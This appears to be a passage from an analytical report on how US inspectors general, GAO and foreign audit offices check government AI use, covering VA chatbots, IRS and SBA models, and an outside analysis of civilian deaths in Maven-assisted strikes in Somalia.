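This result provides almost no evidence of safety. The form had no category for AI, and a safety manager might file a case under what happened to the patient without knowing that a chatbot had written part of the record. The notes had no label that would let anyone find the AI-written ones later. In 2025 the department's National Center for Patient Safety had asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the reporting system, to add AI to the list of causes, but the two agencies had reached no formal decision. The centre's AI lead reported only one meeting about AI with the health service's digital office.

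Because AI-written notes were not marked, the inspectors also could not draw a random sample of them to estimate an error rate. Storing the drafts, as California now requires for police reports, would have solved this problem.

### The department's response

The inspectors made three recommendations to the head of the health service:

1. Define which clinical uses of the chatbots are allowed, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
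2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools such as the scribe should apply to the chatbots.
3. Add AI to existing patient safety programmes and train staff to report AI-related events.

The department agreed with the second and third, and agreed "in principle" with the first. It set a target date of April 2027 for all three.

The second recommendation is weaker than the findings behind it, because the department could satisfy it by evaluating the safeguards and then deciding not to adopt them. The department's written plan goes further than the recommendation requires. A working group will write guidance requiring performance tests before staff use a chatbot in clinical work and monitoring afterwards. The plan also mentions penalties for inappropriate use. The department has so far only promised to write these rules, and the inspectors say they will follow up.

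Some changes came much sooner. On January 15, 2026, three months after they started, the inspectors issued an early warning. It contained no recommendations, according to the page for the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The department still gave the patient safety centre a seat on the committee that assesses AI, and the centre began planning an AI category for the next version of the reporting system. Both steps had been possible before the warning. It seems to have worked because it made a known gap public while the inspectors were still investigating.

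### The tax service's undocumented tests

In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which examines the US tax service (IRS), published a review of five high-impact AI uses that help the IRS select work for its staff. It is unconfirmed whether any is a language model. The IRS began using AI to classify returns in 2017, so most are probably older kinds of model.

| | Of the five uses |
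|---|---|
| No documented impact assessment | 2 |
| Assessment made under guidance older than M-25-21 | 3 |
| No documents on testing | 4 |

*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that IRS managers and data scientists told the inspectors they had checked the data and found it fit for use. They may well have done so, but neither an inspector nor a data scientist who takes over the model can tell whether an unrecorded check was made.

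ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that all five uses draw on a data warehouse whose web page advises users not to rely on it in place of the source systems for operational decisions. Choosing which taxpayers to examine looks very much like such a decision, so there was reason to want a record.

The IRS agreed with both recommendations and promised to finish the impact assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline in memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum requires the IRS to stop using the non-compliant models in the meantime, but neither Bracken nor ExecutiveGov reports that it did. IRS managers said that as of July they had received no guidance from the Treasury on carrying out the memorandum.

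The same inspector general came closer to testing performance in two other reports. The first, published in May 2025, reviewed the models that choose returns for examination. A high percentage of examinations ended with no change to the tax owed, according to the blog Don't Mess With Taxes, and the inspectors suggested using such results to improve the models. An examination that changes nothing is a rough sign of a poor choice, so the IRS already has data on results that many agencies lack. *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (Glover, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the inspectors recommended that the IRS find a way to measure the accuracy of the chat applications it uses in collecting taxes (LLM unconfirmed).

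### What the Government Accountability Office added

GAO works for Congress, so it does not depend on the head of the agency it audits. Its March 2026 report, *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management*, found that the IRS had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, up from ten in August 2022. More than half of these (65) were missing from the public inventory because they were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research.

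GAO also found that staff cuts had reduced the expertise needed to oversee individual AI uses. According to FedScoop, one official told GAO that the IRS might shelve a model for flagging returns because it might no longer have people to do the audits. Others pointed out that fewer audits produce less data for training the models. Similarly, an office that cuts its human reviewers loses the corrections that would have shown where the model fails.

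In May, GAO examined the Small Business Administration (SBA), which makes and guarantees loans to small firms. MeriTalk reported that the agency published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, although the law required one, and released its first, listing seven uses, in March 2026. The SBA had been using machine learning to combat fraud in pandemic loan programmes since at least 2021.

### A fraud pilot that was not on the list

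Four months later, the SBA's own inspector general went further, finding that the agency had no finished AI strategy, no policy on generative AI, and no process for identifying high-impact uses, and that its AI governance board had never met (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

In January the SBA signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, though it is unconfirmed whether the pilot uses a language model. The inspectors found that the pilot was missing from the agency's inventory. They believed it was high-impact because it could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent, but SBA managers told them it did not meet that definition.

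The managers' position is weak because a fraud flag can lead to an investigation or a prosecution, and the agency had said in July that its work with Palantir was meant to help with both. The managers could make the usual reply that the flag is not a principal basis for the decision, since an investigator looks at the evidence before anything happens to the borrower. The inspectors could not settle the question because M-25-21 leaves the classification to the agency. The SBA accepted all six of their recommendations, including one to create a better process for identifying high-impact uses, but it could follow that process and still decide that this pilot is not high-impact.

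Inspectors at the Department of Agriculture compared its AI inventory with security records. According to MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds*, 73 of 82 AI uses had no authorisation to operate, which department rules require for every IT system. The inspectors also could not confirm that the inventory was complete, because the department relied on its offices to report their own tools once a year. The department promised changes by December 2026, including mandatory impact assessments and a continuously updated inventory.

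### Audit offices in other countries

National audit offices elsewhere have used different methods. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed public bodies for its 2024 report on AI, and 37% of respondents said they had deployed it. Such a survey measures how widely AI is used but not whether it works. The Australian National Audit Office reviewed how Australia's tax office governs AI and in 2025 judged its governance only partly effective.

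The Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that three met all its basic requirements. That audit predates ChatGPT, so it is evidence about audit methods rather than language models. Canada's auditor general used the most direct method, asking the revenue agency's chatbot six tax questions during a 2025 audit of the agency's help lines. The chatbot answered two correctly. Six questions are far too few for a reliable error rate, but the test revealed errors that a review of governance documents could not have.

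### Counting civilian deaths from outside

When no auditor will publish, outsiders sometimes try to measure the results. In November 2026 the monitoring group Airwars published an analysis of US strikes in Somalia before and after early Maven tools arrived there in December 2017. The tools were image-recognition models that detected objects in drone video, not language models, so the analysis is useful here mainly as an example of what outsiders can learn without official access.

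Airwars compared the two years before the tools were introduced with the two years after. The figures come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny that summarizes the version in *The Intercept*. The deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
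| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 are due to more strikes and 19 to more deaths per strike. With only 64 strikes in the first period, the small rise from one strike in seven to one in five could easily be due to chance.

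The number of strikes could itself be an effect of AI, since Maven was meant to find more targets faster. But the rules changed at nearly the same time. The Intercept (2020) reports that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The looser rules applied to the whole later period but only to the last nine months of the earlier one, so they could account for much of the difference even if AI had no effect. A better test would compare those nine months with the months just after December 2017, although it would involve few strikes.

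Strikes in Somalia are also hard to attribute because several forces carry them out. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that analysts can mistake another country's strike for an American one. Such mistakes would distort the comparison if they became more or less common after 2017.

The most serious gap, which Shabibi acknowledges, is that the number of strikes aided by Maven is classified. Airwars could count strikes and deaths but could not tell which strikes used the tools, so the analysis does not show that Maven caused the increase. It is evidence against the claim that AI made strikes safer for civilians, because nothing in the data suggests an improvement, though the looser rules could have masked a modest benefit.

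US strikes in Iraq in February 2024 killed a 20-year-old student. The chief technology officer of US Central Command later said publicly that Maven had helped identify the targets, according to Airwars. When investigators then asked about the use of AI, the command said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). If that answer was accurate, even an auditor with full security clearance might find no record to examine.

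### How good a check is an audit?

Audits are slow. The veterans' review started in October 2025, and the department expects to finish its response in April 2027, 18 months later. In the hypothetical benefit office from the first section, reviewers miss eight errors in each round of 400 files. At one round a month, they would miss 144 errors in 18 months. With the doubled caseload, when hurried reviewers miss 24 errors a round, they would miss 432. An audit can prevent later errors, but people already affected need an appeal. A military strike can't be appealed, so almost all the value of auditing one lies in later decisions.

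Military auditors can also be denied access. US law allows the defence secretary to stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing matters that involve sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but the secretary must give Congress the reasons. Even when investigators get access, the public may not see their findings, as with the unreleased report on the Minab school. Inspectors with security clearance could still publish figures that reveal no targets, such as how many strike records contained an out-of-date source.

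Independence is harder to judge from the reports themselves. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including those for defence, veterans affairs, agriculture and small business. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate them. The veterans affairs, agriculture and small business offices still published sharp criticism of their departments' AI in 2026, but outsiders cannot tell whether an office has avoided a more sensitive subject. Most of this criticism concerned compliance with the White House's own memorandum, which may be relevant because that is a fairly safe thing to criticise a department for.

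Unlike a court, an inspector general can recommend changes but cannot order them. Judge McMahon declared the humanities grant cancellations void, whereas the SBA's inspectors could only record that managers disagreed with them about the Palantir pilot. But inspectors can find a problem before anyone complains. A court can act only if someone sues, and a veteran who does not know that a chatbot wrote part of her record is unlikely to do so.

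Agencies have acted on some of the inspectors' and auditors' recommendations, though recommendations are not orders. The veterans' department gave its patient safety staff a seat in AI governance within months, and the IRS says it has already adopted standard procedures for checking data. Outside groups have less leverage, but officials sometimes confirm their findings. Airwars documented the US bombing campaign in Yemen strike by strike, and in August 2026 the Pentagon accepted in a report that two US strikes there had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Congress had required that report, so the admission was not due to Airwars' work alone.

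These changes are mostly to committees, forms and procedures, which are also what the auditors examined. To find out whether human review works, an auditor would have to measure how often reviewers catch errors. The veterans' inspectors could do this fairly easily for the scribe, because the department knows which visits the scribe covers. With the patients' consent, they could have clinicians who had not seen the notes list the important facts from recordings of 200 visits, then compare those lists with the scribe's drafts and the notes the doctors signed. This would show what share of the scribe's errors, including omissions, the doctors caught.
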